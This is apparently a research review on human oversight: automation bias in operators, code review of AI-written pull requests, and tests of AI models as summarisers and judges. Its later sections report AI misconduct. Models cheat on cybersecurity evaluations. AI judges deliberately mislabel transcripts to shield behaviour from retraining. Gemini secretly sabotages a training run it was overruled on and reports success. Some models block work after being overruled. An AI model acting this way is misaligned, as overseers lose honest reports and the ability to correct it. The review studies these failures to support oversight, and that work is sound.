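In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. A system labelled each image "target" or "no target", and participants could give up two points to look again for three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. Participants looked again more often after "no target" than after "target". Describing the task as cancer screening increased checks after "no target" more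 than checks after "target".

Several differences could explain the result. Half the images contained a 3, and the system's "no target" labels were right at most 80% of the time, so misses were common. Participants had no other task and had to click an answer for every image, whereas a container with a green light passed unless someone intervened. Overseers might therefore check more omissions if they were asked to approve some of the items the curator had left out, though neither experiment tested this directly.

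### Following a wrong diagnosis

An alarm only indicates that something is wrong. The Berlin group also studied an aid that named the fault, which gives people a specific claim to test. Participants looked after a spacecraft's life-support system. When a part failed, the aid gave a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve, and the participant had to order a repair. Before ordering it, participants could click to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent changes, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

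The researchers knew which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they could measure complacency as the share of those readings that a participant did not open before ordering the repair. Checking an easy diagnosis took two readings, and checking the hardest also took two deliberate changes to the system to see how it responded. This measure provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for, but it treats complete checking as ideal regardless of how long it takes or how reliable the aid is.

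Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand, then gave 42 of them an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the next one incorrectly.

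While the aid was working properly, participants carried out an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks, with 97.6% for easy diagnoses and 91.1% for the hardest. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, which may have been a sensible way to save effort. Their rate of necessary checks showed little complacency, yet 18 of the 42 (43%) followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. The fault was not too hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 people who worked without an aid identified it correctly.

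Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, reported that the rate ranged from 20% to 75% across the group's earlier studies.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary check, and the other 11 had opened everything they needed to refute it.

Judging by the timing of their clicks, participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because the readings conflicted with what the aid had told them. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. This suggests that they went through the routine of checking without taking in what they saw, but they may also have noticed the conflict and trusted the aid anyway.

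Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. (The 2010 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues reports the same experiment.) Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four misremembered the readings or could not recall how they related to each other. Three of these four recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower flow. Only the fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid, and he couldn't explain clearly why he had followed it. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

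The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The second experiment makes this explanation more plausible than the idea that participants decided to overrule the evidence, but only four people's answers support it. Those answers might also reflect a memory distorted by the diagnosis, since participants gave them after accepting it. Either way, opening a reading is poor evidence that someone has checked. A company that tracked only which readings people opened would have classed 11 of the 18 mistaken participants in the first experiment as fully diligent.

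Making the aid more transparent may not stop operators from following its wrong recommendations. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre in about 75% of trials when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they caught some of its errors. Participants with a more transparent version followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

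### Experience of failures

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44, for whom it was the first wrong diagnosis. In the longer sessions, people who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was working, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. This difference is small compared with the difference in errors, so the early failure may also have made people read more attentively.

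After the aid failed early on, participants' trust ratings for it fell sharply. The ratings slowly recovered much of that loss as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but participants kept checking almost everything.

But what people learn depends on the kind of failure they experience. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students with an aid that both raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault, and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For one group, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure the participants knew about these misses.

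In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the people who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice it before it became extremely serious, compared with 18% (two out of 11) of those who had experienced misses. The people who had experienced misses also checked more readings while the aid was silent, which can reveal a fault it has missed. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others about 14.

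People who had only received a warning seemed to learn the same lesson after one miss. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of the group with the earlier experience. These percentages represent only a handful of people, but the difference at the first miss was statistically significant.

Experiencing misses did not make participants better at catching a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to the earlier diagnoses. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of those readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

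Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study from their group that found the reverse. False diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them look more often when the aid reported nothing. So an engineer who has found a false claim in her agent's reports may start testing every claim in them and still not search the log for what they omit. To learn to do both, she would need training examples of both false claims and omissions.

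Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are more pessimistic. Their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the conclusion about instructions, since people who had been explicitly warned still made many errors. Experiencing failures helped more than warnings, but some people still followed wrong diagnoses afterward.

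### Degree of automation

A more capable aid could make people check less, because it leaves them less to do. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested this by giving each of the 42 participants who had an aid one of three versions, with 14 people per version. The first named the fault, the second also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out those steps once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis.

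When the aid was right, people with the most automated version took about 21 seconds on average to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 for the other two versions. They also kept the oxygen level closer to its target and more often remembered to do a routine task that was due every minute. They seem to have been faster partly because they checked less, since all three versions gave the same diagnoses. For the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but tended to skip the changes to the system that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right.

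When the aid was wrong, five of the 14 people with the most automated version followed it, as did seven with the version that listed actions and six with only a diagnosis. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Manzey and colleagues cite two studies that did find a difference. In one, pilots in a simulation had to respond to ice on the aircraft. Wrong advice harmed their performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice.

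In the last block of the experiment, everyone worked by hand again, without the aid. People who had carried out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start. People whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start, although they had not become slower at diagnosing faults. An overseer may therefore keep the ability to recognise a problem but lose practice at dealing with it, which would make her less able to act on what she finds in the raw records.

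### A second checker

A second checker can catch problems that the first misses. Two independent checkers who each miss 20% of problems would together miss only 4%. But people may make less effort when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call *social loafing*.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 participants, nearly all students, supervise an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. For each of 144 decisions, participants could open two readings to verify what the automation had done. Some worked alone, while others had a partner doing the same checks behind a screen. Those with partners knew that the experimenters would credit both people if either caught an error.

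People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions (78%), while people with a partner checked only 85 (59%). Together, a pair covered 125 (87%), counting each decision that at least one partner had checked. The pairs' advantage over people working alone was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. If both partners had checked as many decisions as people did alone, and had chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137. On these figures, loafing removed about half of the benefit a second person could have brought.

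The advantage of pairs also shrank with time. It was clearest in the first eight minutes and almost absent for most of the remaining 40, as people working alone began to check more and people with a partner slightly less.

Because the automation never made an error, this experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they would catch errors. A second person might still notice something the first looked at but missed. However, Cymek and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did count errors, and neither found that teams did better than individuals. Giving each checker sole responsibility for a different set of records might reduce loafing, but then only one person would read each record.

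### From students to professional overseers

The participants were mostly students who had learned the task within a few hours and had little to lose from mistakes beyond part of a bonus. Professionals may know the system well enough to notice when a reading doesn't fit, and they have more to lose from a disaster. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The student results are therefore better evidence that a problem can occur than of how often it occurs among professionals. The fact that 43% of these students followed a wrong diagnosis doesn't mean that 43% of control-room staff would.

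The sessions were also too short to show how habits develop over months. In the experiment with 88 students, some worked with the aid for 30 minutes and others for two hours before its final error. Among those who had not seen it fail before, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. There is no sign here that people became more careless with more successes, but 20 is far fewer than the hundreds of reports an engineer might read in a year. The experiment also cannot show whether seeing one failure would still make an engineer check carefully after six months without another.

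Faults were far more common in these experiments than in most real systems. The spacecraft had six in a typical 40-minute block, and even in the chemical plant's safest condition one container in 20 was faulty. When 98% of green lights were right, people checked almost none of them. If a curator left out something important only once in 10,000 reports, overseers would have even less reason to look and would be much less likely to have experienced a failure. Higher stakes might make people check more. In the alarm experiments, missing a fault was no worse than reacting to a false alarm, but in a real plant it can be far worse.

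Checking was easier in these experiments than it usually is outside the laboratory. The raw data always showed whether a container was faulty, and the spacecraft's operators had learned which few readings to open for each diagnosis. Someone checking a 4,000-line log has no such list, and much of the log may be ambiguous. The experiments may therefore overstate how much access to raw records improves decisions. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek point out that they may also overstate how readily people obey alarms, because obeying took only a few clicks, while responding to an alarm in a real plant can take a lot of work.

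An organisation could measure how well its own overseers catch errors by planting some in the summaries they receive and counting how many they find. It would need to plant omissions as well as false statements, since people who are good at catching one may be poor at catching the other. The planted errors would also give overseers direct experience of failure, which warnings did not replace.

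## Experiments and repository studies of code review

Reviewing code is more like overseeing AI agents than running a simulated chemical plant is, and its raw view is unusually convenient. On a site such as GitHub, a reviewer reads the description of a pull request and can open the diff with one click. If she misses something in the diff, it is rarely because the diff was hard to open.

An AI can now write a code change, describe it, choose the order in which the reviewer sees the changed files, and comment on particular lines. Suppose the engineer at the online shop is reviewing her agent's pull request for the new payment library. The description may leave out the rewritten refund test, the file list may put that test near the bottom, and a second AI may comment on a dozen other lines. The test is still in the diff, but she will catch the problem only if she reads that far and recognises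 it.

### Reviews that start from an AI's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI's review affects the review a human writes. They planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in small Java and Python programs. Then 29 professional developers wrote 72 reviews of the programs, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from an ideal review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote it themselves but told participants that an AI had.

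Developers given a GPT-4 review kept an average of 89% of its points. Their final reviews listed an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch, but both kinds of review named a median of 50% of the planted problems. Independent developers rated the planted problems as more severe than GPT-4's other points. GPT-4's reviews had already named an average of 42% of the planted problems, so if developers kept all of its correct points, they found only about one in seven of those it had missed. This figure is rough because it compares a mean with a median. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. One of these was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

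Tufano and colleagues also conclude that developers looked mainly where the AI pointed. Developers commented on 484 different lines in total when they wrote reviews from scratch, and on 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. Some of this difference would appear however much else they read, because people who keep the same comments comment on the same lines. Developers with GPT-4's review also added nearly five points of their own on average, so they did look further. But they found few extra planted problems, which is better evidence that the AI's review narrowed their search.

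The AI's review did not save time. Developers took an average of 42 minutes when reviewing from scratch, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the ideal review, though the differences were not statistically significant. They had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes a more encouraging earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues. Seeing an existing comment about one type of bug didn't make participants overlook other types, and it reminded them to look for bugs that developers don't usually look for. A single comment may work as a hint, whereas a full review may give the impression that somebody has already checked the code.

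*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) found that a version of GPT-4 raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised on the same pull requests, although about 40% of its additional comments were meaningful. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4. The ideal review was meant to simulate a much better tool, but because it included every planted problem, it could not show whether people would notice the one serious bug that an otherwise excellent AI had missed. Such an omission matters most with today's models, and the Berlin experiments give little reason to expect people to find it.

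No published experiment seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited the GPT-4 experiment as its evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), from the same month, listed reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as topics for future study.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the AI's comments only after inspecting the code themselves. This saves no time, but reviewers still find whatever they would have found alone.

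Reviewers check some AI output when it is in front of them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI proposed patches in response to reviewers' comments. Time in review rose by 3.0%, which could have been chance (p = 0.095). Reviewers seemed to feel responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as the author's code. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them.

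### File order

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. They then asked 106 people to review a change to five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped these two files for half the participants.

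One bug was a discount function that ignored customers at one membership level. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 60% of people found the bug when its file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last. The other bug, a missing command that led to the wrong shipping charge, was about as easy to find in either position.

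Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in the later history of 330,343 pull requests. They counted a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. The share rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth. This is a very weak association, and position may not be the cause, since only large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The measure is also crude, because it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in the message attached to a change to identify bug fixes, and it classes more than half of all files as buggy. The study is stronger evidence that reading order has at most a small average effect on later bugs than that it has any effect.

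Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. Files with comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that already has problems.

Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found in *Not One to Rule Them All* that reviewers' comments departed from the alphabetical order of the file list in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests. Some reviewers started with the largest change, and others with the tests. Reviews that departed from alphabetical order had comments on a larger share of the files. This doesn't prove that choosing the order makes reviewers more thorough, because someone who comments on more files has more chances to break the order. When reviewers commented on many files, they tended to stay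 closer to alphabetical order.

None of these studies tested an order chosen by an AI. Putting the riskiest files first could help, since reviewers seem to pay most attention to the files they see first. But if the AI underrates a file's risk, as it might with the refund test, it will put that file near the end, where reviewers seem to pay least attention. Reviewers may also see a low rank as a good reason to skip a file, unlike a late place in alphabetical order. An engineer who occasionally starts from a random place in the list would at least read some of the lower files while still fresh.

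### Code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers may read more carefully if they know that an AI wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool and varied the labels between participants.

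Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had a label. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. The researchers take short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether the extra time helped anyone find the faults in the code.

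The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that the AI had done what it was asked. A prompt is useful for this because it doesn't come from the AI, unlike a description. In the online shop, a prompt to replace the payment library would give the engineer reason to ask why the agent had changed what the refund test accepts.

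Labels may have less effect where AI-written code is common. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers varied the author's stated job level and whether the author had reportedly used AI. Job level biased the ratings, but disclosed AI use did not. A label also can't help reviewers choose which changes to read closely if nearly every change has it.

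### Descriptions that do not match the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each one a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type term measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task term measures whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as serious mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

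The formula makes many mistakes. Two of the researchers had judged 600 pull requests by hand. In that sample, 74% of the pull requests the formula flagged had real mismatches, and it flagged 55% of all those with real mismatches. If those rates held for the full set, about 2.4% of its pull requests would have a serious mismatch. The formula would probably miss the rewritten refund test, because a description that mentions tests would match a diff in which a test file changed.

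The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into eight types. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes the agent never made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Claiming a nonexistent change can lead to a commission error, which checking the description against the diff would expose. Understating the scope can lead to an omission error, where the reviewer has no claim to check.

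Project maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. Those they did merge took 3.5 times as long on average, 55.8 hours instead of 16.0. Pull requests with serious mismatches also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, so these differences don't show that reviewers noticed the mismatch and checked more carefully. Some may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and work-in-progress markers.

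The figure for merge time is also fragile. It is based on 115 merged pull requests, but the study's breakdown by agent covers only 112 of them and implies an average of about 34 hours. Three very slow merges therefore seem to account for much of the difference. However, an association with slower merging remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change. For oversight, it matters more that these 115 pull requests were merged than how long they took.

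*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used text-similarity measures to compare descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by humans. More reassuringly, the agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly better than the humans' did. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for humans.

The two results are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, which would exclude most of the serious mismatches that Gong and colleagues found, and a problem in one or two descriptions in a hundred would barely change an average. Ogenrwot and Businge also measured whether the description and the diff concern the same subject, not whether the description is accurate, so "Fix the refund test" would score as similar to a diff that made the test useless. Gong and colleagues had no human comparison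 group, so 1.7% may be no worse than the rate for human-written descriptions. Agents' descriptions are usually about right, but a reviewer can't tell from the description alone when one is wrong.

### How often people read the diff

GitHub publicly records reviews and comments, but not whether anyone read the code. A maintainer who studies every line and merges without commenting leaves the same public record as one who merges without reading, while one who types only "looks good to me" counts as a reviewer. Figures for code "without human review" therefore estimate how much code has no recorded evidence of review, not how much went unread.

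Findings from repository studies also depend heavily on which projects are compared. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Many of the rest had been reviewed only by other AI tools, and humans had reviewed about 16% of the total. But some projects rarely record reviews of anyone's work. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests and 34.5% of the humans' had no recorded review, and a human had reviewed about 30% of each.

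In those projects, however, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of human comments on humans' pull requests. Someone can give such an instruction without having read the diff.

Many pull requests that get no human review are also not merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans.

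Review of merged code may be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same share as for human pull requests. But the reviewer was often not independent. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

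Agarwal, Miller and colleagues show that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who assigned the task counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she doesn't. They also show that either choice is defensible. She didn't write the code, so she can judge it with some detachment, but she chose the task and may already have accepted the agent's account of it. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which suggests that reviews can become more common but more cursory.

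Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found signs of this in open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with evidence of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. The review rate was below 30% for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, though even in early 2024 people had reviewed only about half of the pull requests from such accounts.

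Compared with the rate for all code in early 2024, human reviewers by June 2026 left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code and 46% as many on other code. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. These changes roughly cancel out, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments in total as before. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved or that AI tools now catch the minor problems. But a reviewer with three times as much code to read and no more time will read each line less carefully.

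Some people at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He rarely uses the raw view even though he can still open the diff with one click.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, since a recorded review doesn't show that the reviewer understood the work. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, releases that depended on the work would stop until they could. Nobody has tried this yet. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while a 5% failure rate would require 90 audits for the same chance.

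## Tests of AI models as summarisers and reporters

Experiments with operators and code reviewers show what people do with a curated view. Tests of AI models show what can go missing before the view reaches them. Researchers give a model some records or a task, then compare its account with what they know to be true. An account can hide misbehaviour in at least five ways, which run from innocent to strategic:

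- A short summary drops an event because it is rare.
- A score measures the wrong thing.
- The curator shares the blind spots or leanings of the model it reports on.
- Someone plants text in the records that steers the summary.
- A model reporting on its own work leaves something out.

### Short summaries and rare events

An experiment from July 2026 measured how much a good summary helps a reader who is less capable than its writer. The researchers had in mind an overseer who has 10,000 pieces of AI-written safety research and must decide whether to deploy a new model. To simulate this situation, they invented 48 languages, each with a basic grammar and some rarer exceptions. A strong model received a glossary and 100 phrases with their English translations, and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the glossary and the summary to translate 40 new phrases.

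The best summaries came from Claude Opus 4.8 and were at most 150 tokens long, or about 100 words. Gemma translated 43% of the phrases correctly with one of these summaries and 40% with the 100 raw examples alone, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it translated 50% correctly and did better than with the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages. A short summary by a capable and honest curator could therefore replace all the raw examples for this task, though including them still improved the translations.

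Overseers more often have to judge work than do it, so the researchers also asked the weaker models whether a given translation was right. Gemma was correct 77% of the time with the longer summaries, compared with 50% for guessing, and a summary helped it more than the 100 examples did. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was too weak to translate any better with a summary than with only the glossary, but the summary raised its accuracy in judging translations from 51% to 64%. This is encouraging for overseers who could not do the work they supervise, although even Gemma misjudged nearly a quarter of the translations.

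Being good at the task did not make a model good at summarising it. Given the 100 examples, Opus translated 99% of new phrases correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93%. But Sonnet's best summaries helped Gemma only about as much as 15 raw examples, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. A model may be able to translate a phrase by following the pattern of similar ones, without stating the rule. To summarise, it has to state the rule correctly, decide which rules are important enough to include, and word them so that the reader can apply them. The wording mattered a great deal, as Gemma did better with Opus's summaries than with the complete rulebook the researchers used to build the languages. An agent's skill with payment software is therefore weak evidence that its morning report will be good.

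In one language, the prefix "donu-" marked the object of a sentence if the object was an animal. Opus wrote this down correctly, but Sonnet wrote that the prefix marked a singular object. One of the raw examples, the phrase for "pots do not chase frogs", has the prefix on a plural noun. Checking Sonnet's rule against that example would have refuted it, but a reader with only the summary would have had no reason to doubt the rule.

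All the summarising models omitted rules when limited to fewer than 150 tokens. Opus was the best at keeping the rules that applied to the most phrases. Prioritising those rules is right for average accuracy but could be wrong for oversight, where a single deleted database can matter more than a thousand routine edits. The researchers list missed rare findings as a risk. However, a rare rule in their languages mattered only for the few phrases it affected, so the experiment cannot show how often a summariser would omit a rare but serious event.

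The researchers then gave some of the 100 examples the wrong word order. Summaries got worse as the share of wrong examples rose. Opus often stopped committing itself to a word order when the examples conflicted, whereas Sonnet went on stating one even when half of them were wrong. Opus's caution would have been only partly useful to an overseer. For one language with a fixed word order, where half the examples were wrong, it stated as fact that the words could come in any order, which would not tell her that the records contradicted each other. The planted errors were also unusually easy to notice because they disagreed with one another as well as with the correct examples, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake every night will produce records that agree.

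The researchers state that summarisation does not help if the summariser is scheming, meaning secretly working against the overseer. Gemma needed the summary because it could not work out the grammar well by itself, so it would have been ill-equipped to recognise a false rule. The experiment did not pair the raw examples with a deliberately misleading summary, so it shows that raw records help alongside an honest summary, but not how well they protect a weaker reader from a dishonest one.

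### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A score reduces a whole run to one number. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compared scores with transcripts for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that involve finding a hidden piece of text. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution on the internet. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1%. Cheating inflated individual models' scores by up to five times.

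As designed, the scoring program checked whether the model had the right answer, which is a poor measure of skill if the answer is available online. "All tests pass" has the same weakness when an agent can edit the tests. Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instruction listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

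Kouremetis found the gap by auditing all 1,518 transcripts individually. Earlier audits had suggested that cheating was negligible. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, had found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of similar tasks. The two figures cover different models and count different things, so NIST did not necessarily overlook anything, but an overseer who relied on the lower figure would have had little reason to open a transcript.

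CAISI, an AI standards centre within NIST, built an AI tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. The tool helps because nobody could reread them all, but it also selects which transcripts the evaluators see, so they would need to check some of the ones it passed as clean.

Cybersecurity tasks may be unusually easy to cheat on, because the answer is a short piece of text that somebody may have published. The results are good evidence that a score can be badly wrong without looking wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens in ordinary software work.

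### Judges that share a model's leanings

Companies also use AI models to read transcripts and label them, so that people need to read only the labels. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested whether such a judge would label another model's behaviour correctly if the judge disliked the consequences. The test used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help maintain a surveillance system. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

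In one version, the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of the behaviour they showed. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers said this about the "compliant" label instead, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the judges expected the label to do. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant" but then answered "compliant".

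A manager who saw only these labels on a dashboard would have concluded that the model had done as it was told. If she had opened almost any of the transcripts, she would have seen a refusal. The hidden behaviour was arguably admirable, but a judge that protects conduct it approves of is no more useful for measurement than one that protects fraud.

Judges from other companies made far fewer errors, with GPT-5.5 mislabelling 11.1% of transcripts and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. The comparison is not fair, however, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Other companies' judges might mislabel transcripts to defend different values. Choosing a curator from a different developer may be sensible, but this experiment does not show that overseers should always do so.

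A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, usually because it refused to choose one. This is a large improvement for an overseer, because she has a reason to open a transcript that lacks a label, while a wrong label would discourage her from checking.

There is less evidence about shared blind spots, where neither the agent nor the curator notices a fault. The Claude judges had noticed the refusal and mislabelled it anyway, so their error was not a blind spot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of coding sessions is slightly more relevant because their AI judge tended to favour the agent, but they did not establish why. A direct test would take faults that one model had failed to notice in its own work and compare how often a copy of that model and an unrelated model found them.

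### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent that writes its own report has the best opportunity to leave something out. Lynch and colleagues built a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team planned a training run to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. According to the simulated messages, Gemini had objected, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted what it could post.

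In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, Gemini substituted zeros for the data that specified what to remove. The training job ran for three hours and finished normally, but it removed nothing. Gemini then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully", with stable training and no operational errors. It did not mention the substitution.

Each of those statements was true of the job, so a cross-check of the report would have confirmed it. The job's log also indicated success. The evidence was in the record of Gemini's actions and in the data file. A raw view of an agent's work therefore has to include what the agent did, since the output of the programs it ran may look normal.

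Before releasing the model, the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini then disclosed what it had done. It later wrote that her questions had "left me no room to lie by omission". Unlike the sender in the disclosure models, Gemini could have lied in its answer, and in other runs it made up the results the team expected.

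Gemini interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models concealed none in 200 runs, although many of them blocked or changed the work and told the team. These rates do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and had adjusted this one while testing Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. The counts depend on an AI judge's labels, which readers can check because Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts.

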